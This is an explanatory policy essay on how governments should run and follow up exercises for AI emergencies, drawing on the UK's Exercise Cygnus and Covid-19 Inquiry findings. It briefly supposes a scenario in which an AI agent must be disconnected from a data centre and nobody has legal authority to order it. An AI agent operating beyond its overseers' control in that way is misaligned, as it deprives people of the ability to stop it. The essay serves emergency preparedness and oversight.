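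Before they write the scenario, organisers of an AI exercise should reserve money and staff to fix the faults it reveals. Each fault needs someone responsible for fixing it and a deadline, and officials should test the fix. If a foreign contact didn't answer a call at 10:30 during the exercise, for example, somebody can call again at an unannounced hour the next week.

The lessons also have to reach the people who need them. England's Local Government Association got the Cygnus report only after another body took legal action in 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six, except where national security prevents it. The UK Government's *UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) accepts the principle for its largest exercises but warns that publication may take up to 12 months. Much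 of an AI exercise might be secret, but hosting companies and hospitals could still receive the findings that concern them.

### Whether rehearsal gives false confidence

Critics of exercises can point to Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary when Covid-19 arrived. He told the Inquiry that he had known about Cygnus and the board that followed it, and "found that reassuring", because there was a structure to make things happen. But Cygnus's evaluators had said that the country wasn't ready, and the board was then in, or close to, its long gap between meetings.

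An exercise can also prepare people for the wrong emergency. Cygnus began in the seventh week of its simulated outbreak, so participants had no chance to practise stopping the virus early, and no exercise in any part of the UK had tested mass contact tracing or lockdowns. American exercises had assumed that the health department would lead, but FEMA, the disaster agency, took over in March 2020. Officials who always rehearse with a helpful AI developer might similarly not know what to do if a company stopped cooperating.

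The Inquiry acknowledged that exercises are expensive, distract ministers from urgent work and may not match the actual crisis. It still judged that the advantages outweigh these drawbacks, and recommended that outside experts challenge each scenario by asking "what if" questions. For an AI exercise, these experts might include a security professional who expects an ordinary cyberattack and a researcher who expects something much worse.

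Cancelling exercises wouldn't remove false confidence either, because officials would then rely on untested plans, as the council did in Scotland. Ian West and Keith Gologorsky make a similar argument about government cybersecurity in *Train as you fight* (2026), which calls for realistic, military-style exercises to find the blind spots that checklists miss.

How officials report the result may matter most. A minister who hears only that the government "has held an AI exercise" will probably feel safer than one who hears that it passed three parts out of eight and that nobody could legally order the data centre to disconnect the agent. Britain plans a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030, but officials could retest a failed part within a month in an hour-long drill.
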